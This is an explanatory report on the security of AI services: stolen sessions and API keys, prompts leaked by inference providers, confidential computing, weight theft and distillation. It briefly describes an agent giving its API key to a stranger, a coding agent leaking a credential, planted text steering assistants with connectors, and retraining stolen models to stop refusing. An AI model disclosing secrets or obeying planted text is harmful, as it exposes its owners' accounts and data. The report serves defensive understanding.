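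*Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic told some Claude users that their computers were probably infected with malware. Anthropic revoked the thieves' access and refunded unauthorised charges. In one case, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage*, a thief used a stolen session to create new OAuth tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. When this happens, the victim has to cancel the new tokens as well as end the stolen session.

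The Drift attacker broke into one company and got tokens for hundreds of others, whereas infostealers have to infect many computers to gather 300,000 logins. SpecterOps notes that Drift's customers probably thought of it as an approved app inside Salesforce, but Salesloft held the tokens, and anyone who broke into Salesloft's cloud could use them. The damage from stealing stored credentials therefore depends mostly on how many systems they open and what those systems contain, including further credentials.

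Old credentials, including those held by services that hardly anyone uses, can still open live accounts. The tokens stolen from Context.ai belonged to users of its "legacy and experimental products", OpenCode was about to shut down the system that leaked, and SpyCloud was no longer a Salesloft customer.

The attackers didn't have to trick the model or even send it a message to steal from Salesloft, Context.ai or OpenCode, so a safer model would have made no difference.

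### The resale of stolen access

Many stolen keys end up with resellers, which Unit 42 calls "transfer stations". A reseller pools keys and runs a program that passes buyers' prompts to the real provider, switching between keys. Kirk found discounts of 70% to 90% on standard subscription prices. Many of the advertisements appear on Chinese-language marketplaces, and Kirk thinks it highly probable that people in China use these services to reach American models they can't buy directly. Buyers run the same risks as with any other intermediary.

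Unit 42 has handled cases in which criminals connected an exposed credential to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges. Kirk mentions a bill of about the same size, possibly the same one. A much smaller theft can still seriously hurt a small company. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that three developers in Mexico, who normally paid about $180 a month, say someone used their stolen Google key to run up about $82,000 in two days.

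The size of this market is a poor guide to the amount of theft, because some sellers don't steal from customers. Poison Claude, a reseller with nearly 900 active users, collected the $100 credits that Amazon gives to new cloud customers and sold the model access those credits paid for. Others open fake accounts in bulk to get free trials.

Stolen keys were already circulating in 2023. Dark Reading's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4* describes one person who claimed to have found more than 1,000 working OpenAI keys in public code on the programming site Replit, and who shared them with a group of over 800 members. A year later, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an Amazon key as a test. Attackers tried it within minutes, and about 40 days later they sent more than 75,000 prompts through it in two days. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered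 by researchers* reports that most of the prompts were sexual role-play and a small share involved child sexual abuse. A company whose key is stolen this way could have to pay for such prompts and explain why they came from its account.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that a stranger obtained one of its API keys and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but an error in its AI-written code silently turned the check off. The stranger found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. The theft was harder to notice because METR was used to heavy traffic and strange error messages, and because the model developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill for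 them.

The model did play a part in this case, because an agent handed over the key, but the stranger could only ask for it because the login check had failed. The researcher's key worked only for public models. METR keeps its keys to unreleased models, and to models without their usual safeguards, behind stricter barriers. A thief with one of those keys could have used a model that its developer had judged unready for the public, without stealing the weights.

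### What AI services add

Companies gave software broad access to their systems long before LLMs, and an attacker can steal that software's tokens too. *Domino Effect* argues that AI makes the problem worse because an assistant needs data from more sources to give good answers. In its example, an ordinary tool connected to a customer database might need only contact details, while an AI sales assistant also needs e-mail, calendars, deals in progress, past conversations and the product catalogue.

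*Domino Effect* bases this argument on the Drift theft, which is weak support for it. The attacker's known commands queried Salesforce for accounts, opportunities, users and support cases. Salesloft's notices about the interruption show that its main product, which helps sales teams schedule e-mails and calls, also exchanged leads, contacts, accounts and opportunities with Salesforce. An attacker with that product's tokens could have found many of the same records without involving a chat agent.

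The Vercel breach fits the argument better. People have a reason to give an assistant access to their whole Google Drive, because they can't know which file will hold the answer to a future question. But backup and search programs request similar access. Showing that AI services get wider permissions would require comparing what a large sample of AI apps and other apps request, which neither Trend Micro nor OX Security does.

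The resale of stolen keys is more clearly a new risk, although criminals have long used stolen cloud accounts to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. Access to a leading model is expensive and, for buyers in some countries, hard to get legally, so a stolen key is easy to sell even if its owner has no secrets worth stealing. An attacker can also leave a token where it is and plant text that causes an assistant with connectors to use it, which is rarely possible with ordinary software.

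## Can a platform be kept from retaining or leaking prompts?

If a provider deletes each prompt after answering it, an attacker who breaks into its storage will find few prompts there. Customers can ask a provider to promise this deletion in a contract. They can also look for a service that runs on hardware designed to stop even the provider from reading prompts.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to keep prompts and answers after it has served a request. anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) defines ZDR more cautiously, as not "routinely" storing them, and the caution is justified. The server still holds the prompt in readable form while the model works on it. A ZDR agreement also can't sensibly cover features that need storage, such as saved files. According to OpenAI's developer documentation,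 even under ZDR the company may keep images for human review if its scanner flags them as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's retention rule for its Mythos-class models makes ZDR unavailable on them.

Within these limits, keeping less data does protect customers. The New York Times order did not affect OpenAI's ZDR customers. When records were stolen from Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, they came only from sessions outside Privacy Mode, a setting that restricts what happens to users' data. Cursor had given Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, a key to a storage area the two shared, and Fireworks exposed the key. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, an attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, and found working credentials in some of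 them. The attacker used these credentials to get into other Cursor systems. On 29 October 2026 the attacker put a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users. Cursor says the attack did not affect people who had turned Privacy Mode on.

ZDR is weaker when a request passes through several companies. OpenRouter, for example, gives developers one API for hundreds of models and forwards each request to an inference provider, a company that runs the model. If a developer marks a request as ZDR, OpenRouter sends it only to providers that have promised not to store it. But HD Moore of the security company Dragos told Cybernews, in *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The provider may pass the request to another company that has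 promised the developer nothing.

Developers can also easily choose the wrong setting. OpenRouter's default settings allow it to use providers that store data, according to anoni.net. Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train models on prompts, but not those that only store them.

### The Dragos experiment

Customers can't inspect a provider's servers, so they normally have to trust it to delete their prompts. Moore, who created the widely used network security testing tool Metasploit, found a way to check some of this from outside and published the results on 19 November 2026 in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

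From July to November, his team sent nearly two million prompts to popular AI services. Each prompt contained its own canaries, fake secrets that existed nowhere else. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, these were a web address, a login, and a key to a real but empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use them. When somebody used one, the team could look up which prompt it came from and which model and service had received that prompt.

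The team also traced which companies a prompt passed through. It used error messages, which can contain another company's error message, and the servers that fetched images linked in the prompts. It mapped about 2,000 routes this way, and hundreds of them included a system it could not identify.

Cornelißen reports in *Dragos* (2026) that at least three hosting providers showed signs of a break-in, the earliest dating from mid-July. None of them knew until Dragos told them. In the worst case, in the second half of October, attackers copied every prompt that the team sent to one provider during a few short periods. They got about 200 AWS keys and tried some of them within hours. They then made tens of thousands of requests to AWS, looking for stored files and trying to give themselves more access. At the other two providers, some of the stolen prompts carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag.

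The AWS accounts contained nothing to steal, but the providers were handling real customers' prompts at the same time, and Cybernews reports that the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Dragos also found people reading prompts without breaking into anything. On one marketplace, which it didn't name, each request goes to the cheapest reseller. A reseller can read and keep what customers send just by switching on ordinary logging. Some evidently did, because people on what looked like home internet connections tried the planted logins on Dragos's test servers, one attempt at a time.

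Dragos's post also described a Chinese AI developer whose systems opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the settings gave no visible protection. An internet connection in Singapore repeatedly opened the links two to three days after the team sent them. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that Moore later identified the developer to Reuters as MiniMax.

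The leak happened only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud. Moore saw no such leak when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own servers. This is the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison between the platform and the model, because the models came from the same developer and the leak depended on who was running them.

Weeks after the team sent MiniMax one of the links, it appeared in a chat channel on Feishu, which companies use for internal messages. Devices in Beijing and Shanghai then opened it. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes what is probably the same link, first opened from China 24 days after the team sent it. The Singapore connection apparently stopped collecting links on 22 October. After that, somebody tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts. According to BOL News' *Chinese AI firm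 MiniMax faces data security concerns*, it is unclear who this was or whether they got any code.

### The providers' explanations

In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026), OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's offer of one model. OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems, that it had notified all customers who might be affected, and that it would adapt Dragos's method for regular use.

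OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed, and Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that Dragos had not named them either. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. So does *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, which relies on a report by BleepingComputer. OpenRouter's post links to notices from these three companies, which may be why they were identified as the ones removed.

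The three notices describe different failures. Together AI disclosed on 21 November that somebody had downloaded samples of customers' prompts, as Faisal reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026). The company says it was authorised to collect the samples, which it did for software testing, mainly on four days in June and July. It kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. An AI coding agent then put a credential for that repository into public code on GitHub, a mistake many human programmers have also made. The stolen samples included five decoy credentials that researchers had planted.

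An attacker broke into a server at Phala that was answering requests for a DeepSeek model. The breach affected requests that OpenRouter sent on 21 and 22 October, and possibly some sent until 8 November. The attacker also obtained credentials used by applications on the affected machines.

Novita reported that, from 28 May to 11 November, a routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API. A customer might have picked Novita to keep prompts away from MiniMax, and would have had no way to notice the mistake.

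Of these three leaks, only Together AI's depended on stored prompts. An intruder on a live server can copy a prompt while the server is processing it, and deleting the prompt afterwards doesn't remove the intruder's copy. Even if Novita had immediately deleted its own copy of every request, it could still have sent the text to MiniMax.

Novita's notice doesn't describe a break-in, so Novita is probably not one of the three breached providers in Dragos's study. At least one of those three has therefore probably not disclosed its breach publicly. That would fit OpenRouter's remark that some affected providers had published nothing.

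In its own explanation on 24 November, MiniMax said that a security system had extracted web addresses from requests forwarded by other companies, logged them, and opened some to check for threats. This included requests marked ZDR. It said it had turned the system off for the forwarding routes it had confirmed, and had deleted the stored addresses. In the requests it examined, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached outsiders.

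Automatic checking would explain the visits from Singapore but doesn't obviously explain why a link appeared in a chat channel weeks later. An employee investigating a suspicious address might have pasted it there. MiniMax's statement did not mention the chat channel or the attempts to download code.

Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells MiniMax's models, had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to avoid having customers' data processed in China. It stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers who had used three of the models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed. Chinese rules forbid AI providers to keep identifiable records unlawfully or pass them to others, but anoni.net notes that the rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they probably didn't protect Atlas Cloud's customers.

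Dragos is a security company and gains from the publicity, but the companies involved have corroborated its main findings. Together AI and Phala confirmed thefts, Novita confirmed misrouting, and MiniMax confirmed that it had opened links from ZDR requests.

### What canaries can miss

The count of three breached providers can't be converted into a leak rate, because Dragos chose which services to test and providers that received more prompts had more chances to be caught. Techno-Science cautions that the study doesn't show that all AI providers disclose conversations. The results also provide little evidence about the risk to customers who send requests directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, since many of the problems arose at routers, resellers and smaller hosts.

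A leak can also happen without anyone using the canaries. Someone who wants product plans or source code may never try an AWS key, and a company that secretly trains a model on prompts has no need to log in anywhere. A careful thief may suspect that a key is bait. Any thief can use only the canaries in the stolen material, and at Together AI there were just five.

The web addresses have the opposite weakness, because a visit to one may be innocent. Large American providers also came back to fetch addresses after a request, according to anoni.net. A safety scanner or a model with a browsing tool might do that. An attempt to log in with a planted password is much better evidence that somebody has misused a prompt.

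If a tester sends canaries to a leading provider and nobody uses them, the strength of this evidence against a theft depends partly on how many stolen keys a thief would try. Suppose thieves copy a share *p* of the provider's prompts at random and try the keys in a share *q* of what they copy. If the tester sends *n* prompts with one canary each, the chance that nobody uses any canary is (1 − *pq*)^*n*. For example, suppose a thief copies one prompt in 1,000 and the tester sends 10,000. If the thief tries every key, the chance that no canary is used is about 0.005%, so this result would be strong evidence against such a theft. If the thief tries only one key in 100, the chance rises to about 90%, and the same result would be very weak evidence.

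These numbers are invented, and thieves may not copy at random. A thief interested in a single law firm will take only that firm's prompts, however many the tester sends. The test is good at exposing thieves who copy everything and try every key, but a state-backed spy inside a large provider would probably behave differently.

Dragos still advises customers with sensitive material to go directly to a first-tier provider if they can't run a model themselves. This is sensible mainly because fewer companies then see the prompt. Dragos also advises them to choose the companies behind a router by name, filter out secrets before sending anything, and plant their own canaries. A filter can detect an AWS key by its format but not a confidential sentence.

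### Confidential computing

A technical barrier could protect prompts even if a provider broke its promise or an intruder got into its servers. Encryption already protects a prompt on its way to the server. But the server has to decrypt the prompt for the model to process it at a practical speed, and whoever controls the server can then read it.

Confidential computing closes most of this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and encrypts the enclave's memory with a key held inside the chip. The server's operating system, its administrators and any intruder who has taken over their accounts can't read this memory in the ordinary way. Intel and AMD offer this in server processors, and Nvidia offers a version for its AI chips.

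The customer's device also has to know that it is talking to a real enclave, and which program is running there. It finds out through a procedure called attestation:

1. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it.
2. The processor signs this fingerprint, together with the enclave's public encryption key, using a secret that ultimately traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
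3. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects.
4. If everything matches, the device encrypts the prompt so that only this enclave can decrypt it.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If a provider installs software that logs every prompt or forwards it to another company, the processor will sign that software's fingerprint like any other. Novita's routing mistake could have happened on an attested server, if the mistake was in the attested software. An independent reviewer therefore has to examine the code, and customers need a way to confirm that the server is running the examined version.

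Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to keep prompts from being retained or leaked. The system, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac on servers that use Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the fingerprint of every software release in a log that it can add to but not secretly rewrite, and a user's device won't send a request to a server whose software isn't in the log. Outside researchers can download and inspect the software. Apple left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use, and the servers are supposed to keep nothing from a request after answering it. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address and makes it harder for an attacker to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

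Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips inside protected environments, and the phone checks the servers by attestation before sending any data. Google first used it for features on its Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings. NCC Group, a security company that reviewed the system for Google, found that an attacker might, under some conditions, use timing to link a request to a user despite the relay. Google considered the risk low because the system handles so many users' requests at once.

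These designs suit short tasks completed in a single request. A chatbot with a long history must keep it on the user's device or in storage that the provider can't decrypt. Connectors are even harder to protect because they send text outside the enclave. If the furniture importer's assistant searches the mailbox or messages a supplier, the mail provider's security matters as much as the chip's.

The hardware is also vulnerable to physical attacks, and in 2025 researchers published two that work on Intel and AMD enclaves. For Battering RAM, a team including researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a circuit for about $50 that sits between the processor and an older type of memory. It behaves normally while the computer starts, then redirects some of the processor's memory traffic to locations the attacker can access. For TEE.fail, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue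 University and the company Synkhronix recorded traffic to newer memory with equipment costing under $1,000. The same data at the same address always looked the same when encrypted, and they used such patterns to recover secret keys, including keys used for attestation. An attacker with an attestation key can make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one. The TEE.fail researchers said this also undermines Nvidia's protection, which relies partly on the processor's attestation.

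Both attacks require physical access to the server, so a remote hacker can't carry them out directly. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their enclaves are designed to stop. That position is reasonable for a company with guarded data centres, though customers still have to trust the people inside. It is much less reasonable for a marketplace of resellers on home internet connections, where the person most likely to read the prompts may own the machine. Neither team attacked Apple's servers, so their results don't show whether those servers would resist a similar attack.

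Phala was among the companies that reported a break-in, even though its main business is hosting software in enclaves. It is unclear from ENTER.CO's report whether the affected server was using an enclave. If it was, the attacker must have got round the protection, perhaps through a mistake in the software. If it wasn't, customers who assumed it was would have been safe only if their own software had checked the attestation.

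### What providers lose when they can't read prompts

A provider that can't read prompts has trouble telling whether a customer is planning a crime, a thief is using a customer's key, or somebody is copying the model by distillation. Owners of stolen accounts have had the same trouble. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that Permiso investigated attackers who ran models on other companies' AWS accounts and found that none of the victims had turned on full logging. AWS's logs left out prompts and answers by default, so the victims could see that somebody had used the models but not what for. That is why Permiso ran its test with a leaked key.

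Some defences require the provider to inspect text before it reaches the model. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), at New York University, propose hiding identifiers in realistic-looking documents and having AI services check for them in whatever users upload. A match could expose malware using a model to sort stolen files, or an employee who has uploaded confidential material. If a service receives only encrypted text, the check would work only inside the enclave.

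Monitoring also creates risks beyond leaving more logs to steal. According to MiniMax, the system that collected and opened customers' private links was meant to detect threats.

There are compromises between reading everything and reading nothing. A provider could run its classifiers inside the enclave and let out only a warning when one of them finds a dangerous request. This might work well when a single prompt is enough to reveal misuse, as with a request for help making a weapon. Distillation is harder to catch this way, because each question can look harmless and the pattern appears only across many requests, possibly from many accounts. To find it, the provider has to keep some record of earlier requests. It can record token counts, times and payment details without opening a prompt, and these reveal less about customers than full text does. Anthropic nevertheless keeps the full text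 for its most capable models, which suggests that it doesn't consider such records enough.

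## What is lost if the model weights are stolen or copied?

A developer can monitor only the requests that reach its own servers, so it cannot see how people use a stolen copy of the weights.

### What a thief gains

A thief avoids most of the cost of building the model. In 2024 RAND cited reports that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

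A well-funded criminal group could afford the hardware to run a stolen model. If a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte, the weights take up one terabyte (TB). A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 TB of memory on those chips, just enough for one copy, and cloud companies rent such servers by the hour. Serving millions of people would take far more hardware, so a thief who wanted to compete with OpenAI would need the backing of a state or a large company.

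The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that making a biological or chemical weapon takes a long time and many steps, so an attacker would mostly need help over many conversations. On a hosted service, a classifier may block any of the attacker's requests, and the company may notice the customer. With a private copy, the attacker can ask as often as necessary and can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

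A developer can cancel a stolen API key but can't switch off a stolen model running on someone else's computer, and later safety fixes don't reach that copy. The thief can also test thousands of prompt injections on the copy in private, then send the ones that work to people who use the hosted version.

The thief does not get customers' conversations, keys or connectors, except for any text that the model memorised during training.

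A thief who steals the weights does not get everything needed to build the next model. RAND treats the know-how for building models as a separate target and lists 44 ways to steal it. A stolen model therefore loses value as its developer releases better ones, unless the thief can keep stealing those too.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study drew on interviews with about 30 experts from government, security companies and AI developers. It lists 38 ways to attack a company's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. It also defines five security levels, based on which attackers each level should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

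| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Login with a second factor, records of who opened sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them, two independent layers of defence |
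| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

The same state can appear at both level 4 and level 5, because the levels differ in how much effort the state makes. A leading state can carry out a level 4 operation more than 100 times a year, but it reserves level 5 operations for a handful of targets.

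The levels are based on expert judgement. In one example, RAND (2024) puts an amateur's chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software below 20%, and the most capable state's chance above 80%. These estimates are for an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker does not obtain them.

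The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels and disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible, partly because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first set of requirements for level 5 in May 2026, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

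Level 3 is a more practical goal. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it down into 262 controls, which it says a company can introduce step by step within six to 12 months.

### The ratings of December 2026

The Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 relied on two unnamed people for its ratings, which placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about the report, according to Daily Sabah. Neither disputed its rating in the replies to the Financial Times that ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

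Anthropic's own documents make the rating believable. The protections it announced in May 2025 were meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and other non-state attackers. They were not meant to stop state hackers who single out the company, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who can get access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop disloyal employees too, so a company could meet Anthropic's 2025 standard and still fall slightly short of level 3. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic said in August 2026 that no leading AI developer had the security needed against state-backed hackers.

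Moving to a higher security level would probably slow the companies down. Rosen, the former White House official who put both companies below level 3, says they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees near sensitive information. Researchers use the weights every day, so each step would make their work harder. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks companies should be "required to do a lot more". A company that slows down on its own falls behind its rivals, which is a good argument for requiring the same of all of them.

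### Known thefts

A security level describes a company's defences, not how often anyone attacks them, and the public record of stolen weights is too short to estimate that. In 2024 RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of Mistral's models. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer, because both developers had given out copies.

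There appears to be no public case of hackers stealing the weights of a leading closed model. As with stolen chats, this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Victims often discover a stolen key through an unexpected bill or strange logins, but a thief who runs stolen weights on private servers causes neither. A company whose weights are stolen may also have no legal duty to tell its customers, since none of their data was taken.

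### Why a terabyte is hard to steal

The large size of a weights file gives defenders an advantage they don't have with most secrets. Copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), about the speed of an ordinary home broadband line, and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s. A 50-byte API key is short enough to copy by hand, and sending it takes less than a thousandth of a second even at 1 Mbit/s.

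In May 2025 Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic described the limits as preliminary, but expects them eventually to be so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being noticed. The limits are among more than 100 controls. Another control requires employees who need access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires automatically.

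A limit on outgoing data has to leave room for the model's answers. If a model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, at about four bytes per token, each user needs 1,600 bits per second, and a server limited to 1 Mbit/s could answer about 600 people at once. But a large service needs many servers, and each group of them holds its own copy of the weights. Under the same limit, a thief who controlled 93 servers could take a different part from each and have the whole file in a day. The company therefore has to monitor the total outgoing data as well as the data leaving each server.

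A thief can also shrink the file by storing each parameter in half a byte, which halves the copying time and usually makes the model only slightly worse. An intruder with enough control may be able to turn off data transfer limits set in software, which is why RAND's level 4 calls for limits built into hardware. Neither kind of limit stops an employee from walking out with a disk.

RAND's experts argued about these limits more heatedly than about most other measures. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously disrupt legitimate work. Both views have some support, because a low limit would barely affect a single chat server but would hinder researchers who move large files between machines all day.

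The same defence would do little to protect customers' data. A 1,000-word conversation takes up roughly 6,000 bytes, which a 1 Mbit/s connection can transfer in a twentieth of a second. A thief could copy a few people's chats almost at once, and more than 160 million such conversations in the 93 days it would take to copy the weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model, the "student", on the pairs of prompts and answers. At each point in an answer, training adjusts the student's weights to make the original model's token more probable. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind as the original would.

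Distillation is an ordinary technique. Toner (2026) told a U.S. Senate committee that large AI companies routinely distil their own models, and that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. Academics also distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about competitors who distil a provider's models secretly and against its terms.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, the developers bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic.

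The prompts focused on what Claude does best, such as programming and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and those grades can be used to train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, similarly accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

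On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory that named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. According to MeriTalk, the agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew.

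Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for restrictions on chip sales to China, so it benefits if people believe that Chinese progress depends on copying. But its evidence about who sent the requests is fairly specific. It says account details identified individual DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its evidence about how much the copying helped is weaker. Anthropic says the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but its figures give the number of requests, not any improvement in the models trained on the answers.

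A rough calculation suggests that distillation can account for only part of a model's training. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many. The developers still had to build a capable model from other data before using Claude's answers to improve particular skills. A small amount of well-chosen data can have a large effect at that later stage, so the copying can still do harm.

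Distillation has other disadvantages compared with stealing the weights. The student model learns only from what the prompts bring out, and its developer needs advanced chips to train it. Final answers also leave out most of the original model's reasoning, which is especially useful for training. DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. In October 2026 the security company Xint reported a flaw in the way OpenAI's service condenses long conversations. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the flaw let researchers move records of reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

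The provider's classifiers also limit a distiller's access to the most dangerous answers. A competitor who asks for thousands of examples of weapons research should receive mostly refusals, whereas a thief with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Anthropic warns that a distilled model probably won't keep the original's safeguards. That is a serious concern if the distilled model becomes capable enough to work out dangerous information by itself, but the distiller doesn't get that information directly from the original.

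The provider has more chances to stop distillation than to stop a theft of weights, because the requests go on for weeks and leave records. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Distillation is still difficult to stop because the companies doing it spread their requests over many providers and cloud services, so each sees only part of the activity, according to the NSA's summary in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

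Researchers have also extracted a small part of a commercial model's weights through its API. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues describe the attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In its last step, an LLM multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers by a large table of weights to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. All of these scores therefore depend on only *d* numbers. The team collected the sets of scores from more than *d* prompts and counted how many sets were independent of one another, which gave them *d*. From the scores they could then work out the table itself, up to a change of coordinates.

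"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. It also revealed their hidden dimensions, which were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers estimated that the same attack on the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack relied on API features that revealed or influenced token scores, which OpenAI and Google restricted after the researchers told them about it. It did not recover the deeper layers, which hold most of a model's weights.

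### Do published weights make theft pointless?

Falcon's objection from 2023, that capable weights were already circulating freely, has become harder to dismiss as open models have improved. In December 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of a model it described as only slightly behind the best American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the company reported no safety tests before the release, and that removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is trivial. A criminal who wants a model without restrictions can download one legally. RAND accepts part of the objection, since it sees no value in guarding copies of a model already public.

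The harm that a theft adds is the difference between what the thief can do with the stolen model and what they could do with the best open model. That difference shrinks as open models improve. If open models need eight months to catch up with a stolen model, and the thief needs two months to get it running, the theft gives the thief a six-month lead. A fraudster who wants convincing e-mails would gain very little from six months with a slightly better model.

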